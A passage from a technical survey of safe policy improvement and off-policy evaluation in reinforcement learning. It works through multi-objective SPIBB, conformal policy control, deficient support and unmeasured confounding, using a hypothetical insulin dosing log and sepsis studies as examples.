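SPIBB treats an action with one record too few as if nothing were known about it. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, replace the threshold with a budget. In every state s, the new policy must satisfy

Σ e(s, a) × |π(a | s) − π_b(a | s)| ≤ ε,

where e(s, a) measures the uncertainty about action a and shrinks as 1/√n with the number of records. In the single-meal dosing log, e is about 0.033 for the standard dose and 0.066 for the high dose at δ = 0.05. Moving from 20% to 50% high doses therefore uses 0.3 × (0.033 + 0.066), or about 0.03 of the budget.

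Nadjahi and colleagues prove that such a policy loses at most εV_max/(1 − γ) relative to the baseline if it is also "advantageous". A policy is advantageous if, in every state, its actions look at least as good on average as the baseline's, assuming the baseline makes all later decisions. Their algorithms meet this condition only if they stop after one round of improvement.

For further rounds, they rely on another theorem, which assumes that uncertainty does not grow too fast from one decision to the next. Scholl and colleagues show that this assumption fails in very simple cases. If a state leads with equal chance to n final states, each has about 1/n as many records as the first state, so its uncertainty is about √n times larger. With a discount factor above 0.71, the assumption fails with only two final states. Their corrected algorithm enforces the advantage condition in every round.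 It also estimates the baseline's values by averaging observed returns, because they could not see how to justify the error limit for values computed from a fitted model.

### One constraint per objective

Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, extend the soft version to several objectives, with costs counted as negative rewards. The user gives each objective k a weight λ_k. In each state the algorithm then solves a small linear program:

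maximize Σ_a π(a | s) Σ_k λ_k Q̂_k(s, a)

subject to the uncertainty budget and, for every objective k,

Σ_a π(a | s) Â_k(s, a) ≥ 0.

Here Q̂_k is the estimated future total of objective k, and the advantage Â_k(s, a) is how much better action a is than the baseline's average choice in state s. A single constraint on the weighted sum would let a large gain in reward offset an increase in harm. A separate constraint on each objective prevents this even if the user picks the weights badly.

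The stated guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no objective falls by more than εv_max/(1 − γ) from any starting state, where v_max is the largest possible value. The error terms grow only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of objectives. Because the advantages are always relative to the baseline, the condition holds after any number of rounds. However, the proof applies Nadjahi and colleagues' theorem to values from a fitted model, the step that Scholl and colleagues could not justify.

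The constraints are also stricter than a limit on total cost, because they apply in each state separately. In the dosing example, the high dose is better for blood sugar control but worse for low-blood-sugar events, for both frail patients and others. Any change in either group would worsen one of the two objectives, so the algorithm would return the baseline. It could not return a policy that shifts high doses from frail patients to the others, even though that policy would lower the total cost. Some hospitals might prefer the stricter rule, since it does not let gains for one group offset losses in another.

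### The importance-sampling version

Satija and colleagues also adapt the split-and-test method of Thomas and colleagues. They use importance weights on the held-out "safety data" to compute a lower bound for each objective, and divide δ equally among the objectives.

The proof covers one policy fixed before the test, but the algorithm maximizes over policies subject to the bounds on the safety data. In practice, it mixes the trained policy with the baseline in ten proportions, tests all ten on the same safety data, and returns the best one that passes. A union bound over ten candidates at δ = 0.1 each would allow an error probability of 1, so it would guarantee nothing. The proof also treats the baseline's average return in the log as its true value, and the experiments use the approximate t bound.

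The operator can test several mixtures of the new policy and the baseline without raising the chance of a false pass by using fixed-sequence testing, starting with the mixture closest to the baseline. Averaging (w − 1) × cost estimates the difference in cost directly, so the operator doesn't need to know the baseline's true cost. With this average, single decisions need no correction for testing several mixtures. Mixing in more of the baseline shrinks the estimated difference and its standard error by the same factor, so either every mixture passes a t test or none does. This doesn't hold in longer episodes, where the weights multiply.

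### Gridworlds and sepsis

Satija and colleagues tested both versions on 100 random 10 × 10 grids in which an agent must reach the opposite corner while avoiding pits. The logs held between 10 and 2,000 episodes from baselines of varying quality. They counted a run as a failure if the new policy took longer to reach the goal than the baseline or entered more pits. Maximizing the weighted sum alone failed often at every log size. Adding the advantage constraints without the uncertainty budget failed often on short logs and less often on long ones.

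Both proposed versions kept their failure rates below δ = 0.1 at every log size, though failures became more common when ε rose from 0.1 to 1. When ε was well chosen, the linear-program version improved on the baseline more than the importance-sampling version did. But the researchers chose ε by measuring policies in one of the true environments, which an operator with only a log cannot do. The method of Le and colleagues had a high failure rate on short logs whatever its settings. With more than 17 objectives, both proposed versions mostly returned the baseline.

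The second test used records of 20,954 intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The researchers grouped patients' conditions into 750 states. The 25 actions combined five dose levels of intravenous fluids with five of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Survival earned 100 points and death −100. A separate objective subtracted 10 points for each rare treatment, defined as one that clinicians had chosen fewer than ten times in the patient's state. The table gives doubly robust estimates for a user who puts all the weight on survival.

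| Policy | Survival score | Rare-treatment score |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Reward only | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Advantage constraints, no budget | 91.6 | 15.2 |
| Multi-Objective SPIBB | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Importance-sampling version | 66.0 | 13.4 |

Optimizing survival alone doubled the use of rare treatments. In 722 of the 750 states, clinicians most often gave no vasopressor, but the reward-only policy recommended one in 562 of those states. The constrained policies stayed within both limits by changing very little. When the user weighted both objectives equally, the constrained policy scored 86.8 on survival and 2.5 on rare treatments, and the policy without constraints scored almost exactly the same. Satija and colleagues call this weighting a rare case in which every method finds a good policy.

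The scores for all new policies are off-policy estimates, and 97.7 is hard to believe. Patients stayed about 57 hours on average, or 14 four-hour steps, and each step discounts the final reward by 1%. If every patient had survived after a stay of the usual length, the score would have been about 90. A score of 97.7 would require everyone to survive and leave within about ten hours.

The constrained policy's score is not certified either. The researchers tuned only ε and set δ to 1, which reduces the guaranteed probability to zero. Even with a small δ, the formula would permit a loss of 100 points at their chosen ε of 0.01. At ε = 0.1, the rare-treatment score was 12.3 by the doubly robust estimate, which is better than the clinicians' 13.6, but 13.8 by the weighted doubly robust estimate, which violates the constraint. Satija and colleagues warn against taking the results as a sign that the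 policies are ready for intensive care.

### Deferring to current practice

*Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (Sharma, Benac and colleagues, 2024) changes the policy only at "decision points", states where some action has at least N records and an estimated value no lower than the baseline's. In all other states, the algorithm defers to the clinicians' current practice, so it does not need the baseline's action probabilities for training.

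The loss is guaranteed to be at most (V_max / (1 − γ)) × √(log(K/δ)/N), where K counts only the state-action pairs with at least N records. States that rarely appear in the log therefore do not widen the bound. For the lingering-insulin log with the same threshold of 7,500, the formula gives about 10 events instead of 66, which is still many times the baseline's total of 0.64.

On records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, the algorithm deferred more than 95% of the time. It was the only method tested with a higher estimated value than the clinicians', though this too was an off-policy estimate. A doctor can review a short list of proposed changes, a practical safeguard that no bound provides.

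*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) describes a method that may abstain for some patients, in which case the baseline policy decides for them. The method then uses separate data to test the combined policy, computing a lower bound on its improvement over the baseline. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, it returned a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time.

### Capping the departure from a safe policy

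*Conformal Policy Control* moderates a new policy instead of accepting or rejecting it. The operator starts with a safe policy π₀, whose expected cost is at most α, and a new policy π₁ trained in any way. The method deploys a compromise,

π_β(a | s) ∝ min(π₁(a | s), β × π₀(a | s)),

so no action's probability, before rescaling, exceeds β times its probability under the safe policy. The smallest useful β gives back the safe policy and a large β gives the new one. If the new dosing policy gives the high dose 95% of the time, the compromise gives it 20% of the time at β = 0.0625, two-thirds at β = 0.5 and 95% at β = 4.75.

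The safe policy's log determines the cap:

1. Start with the smallest β and weight the logged episodes to match the compromise policy.
2. Add one imaginary episode with the maximum cost and the largest possible weight, then compute the weighted average cost.
3. If the average is at most α, increase β and repeat. At the first failure, stop and keep the last β that passed.

To choose an action, the system draws one from the new policy and accepts it with probability min(1, β × π₀/π₁). If it rejects the action, it draws again. At β = 0.5, it accepts every standard dose and about one in ten high doses. This procedure doesn't require summing probabilities over all possible actions, so it works even when the action is a long sequence generated by a language model.

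The theorem limits the expected cost to

α + max(α, B − α) × κ,

where B is the largest possible cost and κ measures how much β changes, in relative terms, when one record is replaced. The operator must be able to calculate both policies' action probabilities, each policy must allow every action the other allows, and the mix of situations must not change. The result also assumes exact weights. With several rounds of deployment these are too expensive to compute, so the experiments approximate them. The safe policy's cost must be clearly below α too. With α set to the baseline's own 0.032, the weighted average would exceed α at the smallest β in about half of all dosing logs.

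In experiments on three regression problems, the method chose which data to collect and kept constraint violations at the 20% target while prediction error fell. In an artificial version of protein design, over 80% of proposed sequences soon became infeasible without control. With targets somewhat above 60%, the search stayed stable and found better sequences, probably because it wasted fewer evaluations. In a third test, violations stayed below the 40% target, while an uncontrolled optimizer exceeded it. Such rates are tolerable when a failure wastes one evaluation, but not when it injures a patient.

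The guarantee also differs from a certificate because it bounds the cost averaged over all the logs that might have been drawn, whereas a certificate's 1 − δ guarantee bounds the share of those logs that lead to a policy over the limit. With α = 0.06 and 10,000 dosing episodes, the method typically chooses about 66% high doses. The chosen policy's true cost exceeds 0.06 in roughly half of all logs and 0.065 in about one in ten. Fixed-sequence testing stops at about 55% high doses, but its policy exceeds the limit in only about 2% of logs.

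A guarantee on average cost may suit a company that calibrates many policies on separate logs, because cautious choices offset risky ones. A hospital with one log has no other policies to offset a risky choice, but it could use part of the log to choose β and the rest to test the resulting policy at its chosen δ.

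## Unknown action probabilities and untried actions

An importance weight divides by the probability the behavior policy gave the logged action. Sometimes the log contains the wrong probability or none. For an action the behavior policy never took, the probability is zero and the weight is undefined.

### A wrong probability

Suppose the dosing log records a probability of 0.25 for the high dose, but the computer actually chose it 20% of the time. High doses then get a weight of 2 instead of 2.5, and standard doses get 0.67 instead of 0.625. The target policy's estimated cost falls from 0.05 to about 0.043.

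In the harmful variant, where the true cost is 0.07, the estimate is about 0.059, just under the limit of 0.06. A t bound would certify that policy in about 12% of logs with 10,000 episodes, 38% of logs with 100,000, and nearly all logs with a million.

*Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) shows that the bias from wrong probabilities can grow exponentially with episode length. For a week of 20 meals, whole-episode weights with this mistake give an average estimate of 0.23 events, when the true value is 1.0.

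The operator can detect the mistake by averaging the weights. Correct weights average 1, but these average 0.933, which is more than twelve standard errors too low in a log of 10,000 doses. The overall average can still be 1 if the recorded probability is too high for some patients and too low for others, so the operator should also check the average within each group of patients.

### Estimating the probabilities from the log

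If nobody stored the probabilities, the operator can estimate them. When there are only a few kinds of patients, the estimate is the share of each kind who got the high dose. If there are too many kinds for that, the operator can use a regression or neural network to predict the logged action. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, found that using estimated probabilities often gives a more accurate result than using the true ones.

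For example, suppose a log happens to contain 2,100 high doses with 168 events and 7,900 standard doses with 158 events. The true probabilities give an estimate of 0.0519, which is too high because the log has more high doses than expected. Estimating the probability of a high dose from the log gives 0.21, which corrects for the excess by lowering the weight on high doses to 2.38, and the estimate becomes exactly 0.05.

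*Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy* (Zhou, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) explains the paradox by showing that, for single decisions, weighting by counted probabilities is algebraically the same as a doubly robust estimate that uses the observed average cost of each action as its model. The gain from using counted probabilities is therefore the gain from adding a cost model, which is small for the dosing cost and large for the mirrored cost.

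Zhou and colleagues also prove that conditioning the estimated probabilities on extra details, such as patient type or earlier decisions, can reduce the large-sample error further, even if the behavior policy ignored those details. State-visit weights are an exception because longer histories make them noisier.

The action probabilities have to come from the same log as the costs. In a small grid task, Hanna and colleagues found that probabilities estimated from a separate log gave larger errors than the true probabilities, because such estimates cannot correct for chance imbalances in the log being weighted.

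### Why lower variance is not enough for a certificate

The proofs of lower variance apply only as the log grows without limit. In a finite log, each weight depends on all the logged actions, so the weighted costs are no longer independent and the exact bounds do not apply.

The estimate is also biased, and can dangerously understate a policy's cost. Suppose the records distinguish 2,000 kinds of patients, with five logged doses for each. For about a third of the kinds, none of the five is a high dose, so the estimate for those kinds omits the high dose's risk. In the harmful variant, the estimated cost then averages about 0.05 instead of 0.07, and a t bound would certify the policy in more than nine logs out of ten. Zhou and colleagues derive a limit on this bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions.

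Estimating the behavior policy with a neural network can cause a similar problem. When Hanna and colleagues tested this on a simulated hopping robot, the estimated reward was too high early in the network's training. It later became too low, because a network that fits the logged actions closely gives them high probabilities and hence small weights. Underestimating a cost in this way would make the new policy look safer than it is.

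The simple dosing log still allows an exact certificate, because the two event rates can be bounded separately without knowing the action probabilities. With exact binomial bounds, the target's cost is at most about 0.058, within the limit. This assumes that no unlogged factor influenced both the dose and the outcome.

### Improving on an unknown baseline

Safe policy improvement has the same difficulty when people made the logged decisions, since nobody can write down their policy as a list of probabilities. Simão, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2020), in *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy*, estimate the baseline by counting and give the result to SPIBB, the algorithm that copies the baseline where data are scarce. Their theorem increases the permitted loss by

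(2R_max / (1 − γ)) × √((3|S||A| + 4 log(1/δ′)) / (2n)),

where R_max is the largest reward or cost of one decision and n is the number of episodes. It also raises the error probability from δ to δ + 2δ′. One step of the proof relies on an informal argument that reusing the log to estimate the baseline can only help.

For the lingering-insulin log with δ′ = 0.01, the extra term is about 1.6 events, while the baseline's discounted total is 0.64, so the formula is again too loose to certify anything here. The method still did well in tests. The table shows how often the new policy beat the true baseline in a simulated helicopter task, over 1,000 logs of each size.

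| Baseline given to the algorithm | SPIBB, 3,000 decisions | SPIBB, 10,000 decisions | Soft version, 3,000 decisions | Soft version, 10,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 93% | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Neural network estimate | 58% | 97% | 76% | over 99% |
| Count-based estimate | 51% | 93% | 79% | 98% |

Not knowing the baseline mattered little with 10,000 decisions. With 3,000, it greatly increased the chance of ending up with a worse policy.

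### Actions missing from the log

No estimate of the behavior policy helps with an action that it never took. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, show that the weighted estimate is then too low by exactly the amount those actions would have contributed. For a cost, the bias is the average over situations of

−Σ π(a | s) × m(s, a),

where the sum runs over the untried actions and m is their mean cost. This is the bias that leaves the lower bound on reward from Thomas and colleagues valid but makes an upper bound on cost unsafe.

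Suppose the target policy gives the standard dose 50% of the time, the high dose 45%, and a triple dose 5%. The log contains no triple doses, so the estimate is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.45 × 0.08 = 0.046, and the t bound is about 0.051. If the triple dose causes an event 40% of the time, the true cost is 0.066, but the operator would almost always certify the policy.

Sachdeva and colleagues showed on an image-classification task that the sign of the rewards matters. They shifted the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0, which does not change which policy is best. Plain weighting then performed much worse, because it treats untried actions as having a reward of 0, which had become the best possible reward instead of the worst. In another example, a policy with a true cost of 0.7 that puts 60% of its probability on untried actions can appear to have a cost of 0.1, even with unlimited data.

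They also prove that the expected average weight and the probability that the target policy takes an untried action add up to 1. In the triple-dose example, the weights average 0.95. A low average therefore signals a problem, but the operator still has to find out whether an untried action or a wrong probability caused it.

### One logged action per situation

Many systems always take the same action in the same situation. In online advertising auctions, for example, the highest bidder always wins. *Breaking Determinism* (2025) explains that randomizing is often infeasible for business or performance reasons, so it looks for methods that can use a deterministic system's logs without changing the system.

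If the old dosing rule always gave the standard dose, every logged dose would have a weight of 0.5 under the original target policy, and the estimated cost would be 0.01 instead of 0.05. If the target policy instead always gave the high dose, every weight would be zero, so the estimated cost would also be zero.

When the logging policy is not random, another source of randomness can occasionally take its place. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues, 2026) uses the randomness in users' clicks, since people may click any item in a displayed list. It weights each click by the probability that the user clicks that item under the new ranking policy, divided by the probability under the old one. The estimate is unbiased if every item that users might click under the new policy could also receive clicks under the old one,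 and if an item's value after a click does not depend on the rest of the list. The click probabilities usually have to be estimated, and errors in their ratio bias the result. The method does not apply to dosing, because patients do not choose among several displayed doses.

### What to assume about an untried dose

The operator must either avoid the triple dose or assume something about it. The table shows the results of applying several options to the same log of 10,000 episodes, using t bounds. A standard dose is one unit of insulin, a high dose two and a triple dose three.

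| Treatment of the triple dose | Event rate assumed | Upper bound on cost | Within 0.06? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain weighting | 0% | 0.051 | Yes |
| Remove it and rescale the other doses | None needed | 0.053 | Yes, for a different policy |
| Extrapolate along a straight line | 14% | 0.059 | Yes |
| Extrapolate by multiplying | 32% | 0.071 | No |
| Rate rises at most 8 points per unit | At most 16% | 0.059 | Yes |
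| Rate rises at most 12 points per unit | At most 20% | 0.061 | No |
| Worst case | 100% | 0.101 | No |

Removing the triple dose and assuming the worst case for it are the only options that don't require guessing how dangerous it is. Under the worst-case assumption, a policy that gives the triple dose 5% of the time uses 0.05 of the 0.06 limit on that dose alone. The other 95% of doses would add at least 0.019 even if they were all standard, so no such policy can pass, however long the log.

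Two models that fit the logged doses equally well can disagree about the untried one. The event rate is 2% at one unit and 8% at two. For three units, a straight line predicts 14%, while a model in which each unit multiplies the risk by four predicts 32%. A doubly robust estimate has the same weakness, since it uses the model's prediction for untried actions and has no logged outcomes to correct it. When Sachdeva and colleagues removed input features from their reward model, the methods that relied on it became much less accurate.

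They prefer to restrict the search to policies that rarely take untried actions, using the average weight to estimate how often a policy takes them. This performed well in their tests and needs no reward model. Banning untried actions altogether did poorly, probably because it often ruled out the best action. A certificate for a restricted policy must still add the largest possible cost of the untried actions that remain.

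Smoothness is a weaker assumption than a complete model. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) assumes a limit on how quickly the mean outcome can change between similar cases, and computes the highest and lowest policy values consistent with that limit. In two partly simulated examples, the resulting bounds were valid and tighter than bounds computed without the assumption. But the log cannot establish the limit outside the range it covers, and in the table, whether the policy passes depends on choosing 8 or 12 points.

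Continuous doses need a smoothness assumption even inside the logged range, because the probability that a logged dose exactly matches the target's is zero. Kernel smoothing counts logged doses close to the target's dose as matches. If logged doses are spread evenly between one and three units and the target gives exactly two, a window of 0.1 units on each side keeps about 1,000 of 10,000 episodes. A narrower window reduces the bias but leaves fewer episodes. If the event rate changes by at most 8 points per unit, adding 0.008 to the upper bound covers the bias. Without this allowance, the estimate can be too low, especially for a target dose of three units, where all the neighboring doses are smaller and presumably safer.

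### Randomizing the next log

The operator can also collect better data. In Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, the best logging policy depends on what the operator knows beforehand. With no knowledge of the target policy or the rewards, choosing every action equally often minimizes the worst-case error. If the operator knows both, the best probability for each action is proportional to

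π(a | s) × √(mean reward of the action).

The same formula works for a yes-or-no cost. For the original target policy, it gives the high dose two-thirds of the time and reduces the variance from 0.104 to 0.0425, which is lower than the 0.0475 from running the target itself. While collecting data, this design produces an average outcome at least as high as the target policy's, which is an advantage for rewards but a drawback for costs. The expected cost during logging would be 0.06, or 600 events per 10,000 meals instead of the current 320.

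Adding a small amount of randomness is safer. Suppose the operator gives triple doses 1% of the time, in place of standard doses. Even if every triple dose caused an event, the expected cost would be about 0.042, so worst-case filling can certify this logging policy from the existing log. The next 10,000 episodes would contain about 100 triple doses. If 10% of those caused events, the t bound for the policy that gives triple doses 5% of the time would be about 0.057, and that policy would pass.

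This is still an experiment on patients, and a clinician would first have to judge whether any triple dose is acceptable. The method in *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) keeps such experiments to a minimum by exploring only the untried actions and using the old log for the rest.

### New items in recommender systems

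Recommender systems face this problem constantly because they keep adding items. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (Kiyohara, Narita and colleagues, 2025) tested several methods on a document-labeling dataset in which 2,000 of the 10,000 labels were new. The safety requirement was a minimum reward of 95% of the logging policy's.

Two methods that predicted the rewards of new items from their features failed the requirement in all 30 runs with each of three logging policies, and their policies earned only 56% to 84% of the logging policy's reward. A method that used the 2015 truncation bound never failed, but it chose new items only 1% to 9% of the time because the bound counts their reward as zero. The method's guarantee is also weaker than it looks, because the algorithm repeatedly checks the held-out data during training to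 adjust its caution, so the final policy is not independent of the data used to test it.

Kiyohara and colleagues then spread the learning over several deployments, each adding to the log. If early policies beat the minimum, later ones may be riskier, as long as the average over all deployments stays above it. With five deployments, the share of new items rose to between 2% and 11%, though two of the 30 runs with the best logging policy failed the requirement. A simpler policy, which followed the old one 95% of the time and picked new items at random the other 5%, never failed.

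Averaging over deployments is reasonable for clicks but risky for injuries. Under the same rule, a hospital whose first policy had a cost of 0.032 could deploy a second one with a cost of up to 0.088 and still average 0.06. To protect the second group of patients, the hospital would have to apply the limit to each deployment separately.

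## Hidden causes of both action and cost

Suppose a physician, not a computer, chose the doses in the log. One patient in five looks queasy before the meal and may not eat it, which makes a high dose dangerous. The physician therefore gives queasy patients the high dose less often, but nobody records which patients looked queasy.

| | Queasy patients | Others | All patients | In the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
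| Chance of a high dose | 10% | 22.5% | 20% | 20% |
| Events after a standard dose | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Events after a high dose | 35% | 5% | 11% | 8% |

Queasiness is an unmeasured confounder, a variable missing from the log that influences both the dose and the event. Only a tenth of the logged high doses went to queasy patients, so the high dose looks safer than it is. The target policy gives the high dose half the time, whether or not the patient looks queasy. Its true cost is 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.11 = 0.065, which is above the limit of 0.06.

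The log is the same as the original dosing log, so the weighted estimate still converges to 0.05. The t bound is about 0.055 with 10,000 episodes and 0.0505 with a million, so more data only makes the operator more confident in a false certificate. A cost model fitted to the log reproduces the same 8% and the same error. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* distinguishes the statistical claim, that the data support a precise estimate under an assumed model, from the causal claim. Only the statistical claim is true here.

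*Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example from sepsis. Undiagnosed heart failure can worsen a patient's outlook and also delay the diagnosis of sepsis, which delays the first antibiotics.

Choosing doses with a random number generator that used only recorded information would have avoided the error in the dosing log. But Namkoong and colleagues point out that automated policies in technology firms often depend on features that nobody logs.

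### Odds that may be wrong by a factor of Γ

When people made the decisions, the operator can assume a limit on how strongly a hidden cause influenced them and compute the worst case within that limit. Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, use a model that compares odds. Write b(a | s) for the probability of an action given the recorded situation, and b(a | s, u) for its true probability once the hidden cause u is also known. The model requires

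1/Γ ≤ [b(a | s, u) / (1 − b(a | s, u))] ÷ [b(a | s) / (1 − b(a | s))] ≤ Γ.

There is no hidden influence when Γ = 1. In the table, the odds of a high dose are 0.25 overall and 0.111 for queasy patients, a ratio of 2.25, so the model holds only if Γ is at least 2.25.

A correct importance weight would divide by b(a | s, u). The model implies that 1/b(a | s, u) is at most 1 + Γ × (1/b(a | s) − 1), which is 1 + 4Γ for the high dose and 1 + Γ/4 for the standard one. In the worst case, every event happened to a patient who was as unlikely as the model allows to get that dose. High doses followed by events make up 0.2 × 0.08 = 0.016 of the log, and standard doses followed by events make up the same share. The worst-case cost with unlimited data is therefore

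0.5 × 0.016 × (1 + 4Γ) + 0.5 × 0.016 × (1 + Γ/4) = 0.008 × (2 + 4.25Γ).

The worst-case cost is 0.05 at Γ = 1 and 0.067 at Γ = 1.5, and it crosses the limit near Γ = 1.29. At the example's true Γ of 2.25, it is about 0.093, well above the actual cost of 0.065, because queasiness biases the estimate less than the worst hidden cause of that strength could.

Sampling error reduces the tolerance further. The worst-case cost is still an average of weighted costs, but with larger weights, so the earlier bounds apply to it. With 10,000 episodes, the t bound reaches 0.06 at a Γ of only about 1.12.

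Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, derive closed-form worst cases of this kind for single decisions and choose the policy whose worst case is best. They do the same for one policy's improvement over another. If the second policy produced the log, its cost is the logged average, which hidden causes cannot bias.

### Justifying a value of Γ

Analysts cannot determine Γ from the log, because the same records are consistent both with no hidden cause and with one, such as patients' unrecorded queasiness, that affects both action and cost. They have to justify a value using knowledge from outside the data.

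*Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (Bruns-Smith and Zhou, 2023) suggests using the recorded variables to judge which values of Γ are plausible. The analyst drops one variable, predicts the actions again, and measures how much the odds change. If dropping smoking status changes the odds of a treatment by a factor of up to 3, a doctor who believes that nothing unrecorded matters more than smoking can defend Γ = 3.

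On intensive-care records of sepsis patients, this procedure gave a Γ of 1.42 at the 90th percentile of the odds ratios and 2.48 at the 99th. In the dosing example, those values would put the worst-case cost at 0.064 and 0.100, both over the limit. Both percentiles also leave out the most extreme cases, although the model is supposed to hold for every patient. The procedure can also underestimate Γ, because the remaining variables partly stand in for the dropped one, while the records may contain no substitute for what a physician notices by looking at the patient.

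It is often easier to report the Γ at which the conclusion fails and ask clinicians whether a hidden cause could be that strong. Namkoong and colleagues call this value of Γ the design sensitivity. For the dosing policy it is 1.29, so the conclusion holds only if the physician's chance of giving the high dose stayed between about 16% and 24% for every patient, which few physicians would vouch for. When the range of possible values is wide, Steier advises collecting data that resolve the confounding. A narrow range is reassuring only if the assumed Γ is right.

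### Many decisions

Hidden causes bias estimates much more when they persist across decisions. Namkoong and colleagues give an example in which a single hidden coin toss decides the outcome and the actions have no effect. With Γ = 2 in their model, the behavior policy takes action 1 about 59% of the time after heads and 41% after tails. After ten decisions, estimates from even unlimited logged data would put the chance of the "heads" outcome at 97% if action 1 is always taken and 3% if it is never taken, when the true chance is 50% in both cases.

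The same thing happens in the dosing example if a patient stays queasy for a whole week of 20 meals. In the log, almost all the patients who got as many high doses in a week as the target policy would give were not queasy. Suppose the operator uses per-decision weights and estimates the action probabilities from each patient's earlier doses. By the tenth meal, queasy patients make up about 2% of the weighted log instead of 20%. The estimate converges to about 0.78 events a week, far below the limit of 1.2, but the true cost is 1.3. If queasiness came and went independently at each meal, the estimate would be 1.0, still too low but much closer.

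A worst-case bound can be too conservative to certify a safe policy, because the possible errors in the weights multiply across decisions. Suppose hidden causes can change the odds of a given dose by a factor of at most 1.5 (Γ = 1.5). The true weight can then be up to 1.4 times the recorded weight for one high dose, and up to 1.1 times for one standard dose. For a week with ten of each, the true weight can be up to about 75 times the recorded weight.

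For decision problems that never end, Kallus and Zhou avoid this multiplication by weighting states instead of histories. They assume "memoryless" confounding, which holds, for instance, when the hidden cause is drawn afresh at each step. Their bounds are sharp, meaning that every value between them fits both the data and the assumptions. In a two-state test where the hidden cause changed the odds of an action by a factor of 3, the bounds at Γ = 3 contained the true value in every version of the environment. But computing the bounds is a hard optimization problem, and the practical algorithm searches locally, so it can miss the true worst case. The reported upper bound on cost is then too low.

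The assumption that the hidden cause is memoryless can be partly tested. Bruns-Smith and Zhou prove that, under some regularity conditions, it holds exactly when earlier history does not help predict the next recorded state or action. History did help in the sepsis records, so they added the two previous states to the current one. Adding a third previous state would have reduced the prediction error by at most a further 2.4%. Kallus and Zhou list fixed traits such as socioeconomic status among the hidden causes their method allows, but Bruns-Smith and Zhou exclude such traits unless the recorded state contains good proxies for them. If the test fails, they advise measuring more rather than using their method.

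The method is a cautious form of fitted Q evaluation. At each step it replaces the average future reward with a mixture of that average and the average over the worst 1/(1 + Γ) share of outcomes. In a simulated five-step treatment problem, a persistent hidden cause led ordinary fitted Q learning to treat aggressively, and it scored −2.34. A version of the robust method that also learns a policy scored −1.86 at Γ = 3, and −1.64 with one earlier state added. Always choosing the moderate treatment would have scored 0, so the robust version reduced the harm but did not find the good policy.

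Other work addresses hidden causes that last a whole episode. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) studies causes fixed at the start, and its methods did significantly better in a sepsis simulator than versions that ignored these causes. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) limits how far such a cause can change the odds of the next state, instead of the odds of the action. An expert on the disease may be better able to judge that limit than an expert on physicians' habits.

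### A hidden cause that acts once

Sometimes an expert makes only the first decision and the rest follow a protocol. Suppose the physician chooses only the first dose of the week and a computer randomizes the other 19. The table compares worst cases under a limit of 1.2 events a week, assuming unlimited data.

| When the physician reacts to a hidden sign | Worst case at Γ = 1.5 | Γ at which the limit is reached |
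|---|---|---|
| Every meal, with a new sign each time | 1.34 | 1.29 |
| First meal only, but the sign affects risk all week | 1.15 | 1.7 |
| First meal only, and the sign affects only that meal | 1.02 | 6.9 |

The crossing of 1.7 in the middle row relies on the fact that correct weights average 1, so if some patients' weights are too low, others' must be too high. Without this constraint, every weight could be raised to its maximum, which would put the crossing at about 1.4.

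Namkoong and colleagues exploit a similar constraint in a bound for one confounded decision, which they compute by fitting a regression with a lopsided squared error. They tested it on simulated sepsis patients, with up to five decisions each, where a hidden cause influenced only the initial choice of antibiotics. With a true Γ of 5, their bounds showed that giving antibiotics at once was better for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A naive bound that just multiplied or divided the weights by Γ failed beyond 1.75. (Their Γ compares the odds under two values of the hidden cause, so the queasy patients would count as 2.6 instead of 2.25.)

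In a second simulation, about speech therapy for autistic children, the hidden cause affected the second of two decisions. With Γ = 2, the ordinary estimate ranked the worse therapy plan higher, and the new bound showed that confounding alone could explain that plan's apparent advantage. The bound provably converges as the log grows, but it comes with no error probability for a log of finite size. Extending it to even a few confounded decisions would need different mathematics.

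### Instruments and proxies

An instrument is a variable that shifts the action at random and affects the cost only through the action. Suppose a computer suggests the high or the standard dose with equal probability, and the physician follows the suggestion, except that queasy patients always get the standard dose. Suppose also that events follow 4.4% of high-dose suggestions and 2% of standard-dose suggestions. If a high-dose suggestion raises the chance of a high dose by 80 percentage points, the high dose raises the event rate by an estimated 2.4/0.8 = 3 percentage points.

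That figure is correct for patients who were not queasy. It is far below the average effect of 9 points because no queasy patient's dose depended on the suggestion. An operator who assumed the same effect for everyone would put the target's cost at 0.035 instead of 0.065. The operator can still certify a different policy, in which the computer makes suggestions and the physician can refuse them. The computer randomized the suggestions, so the ordinary methods apply as long as physicians keep refusing in the same way.

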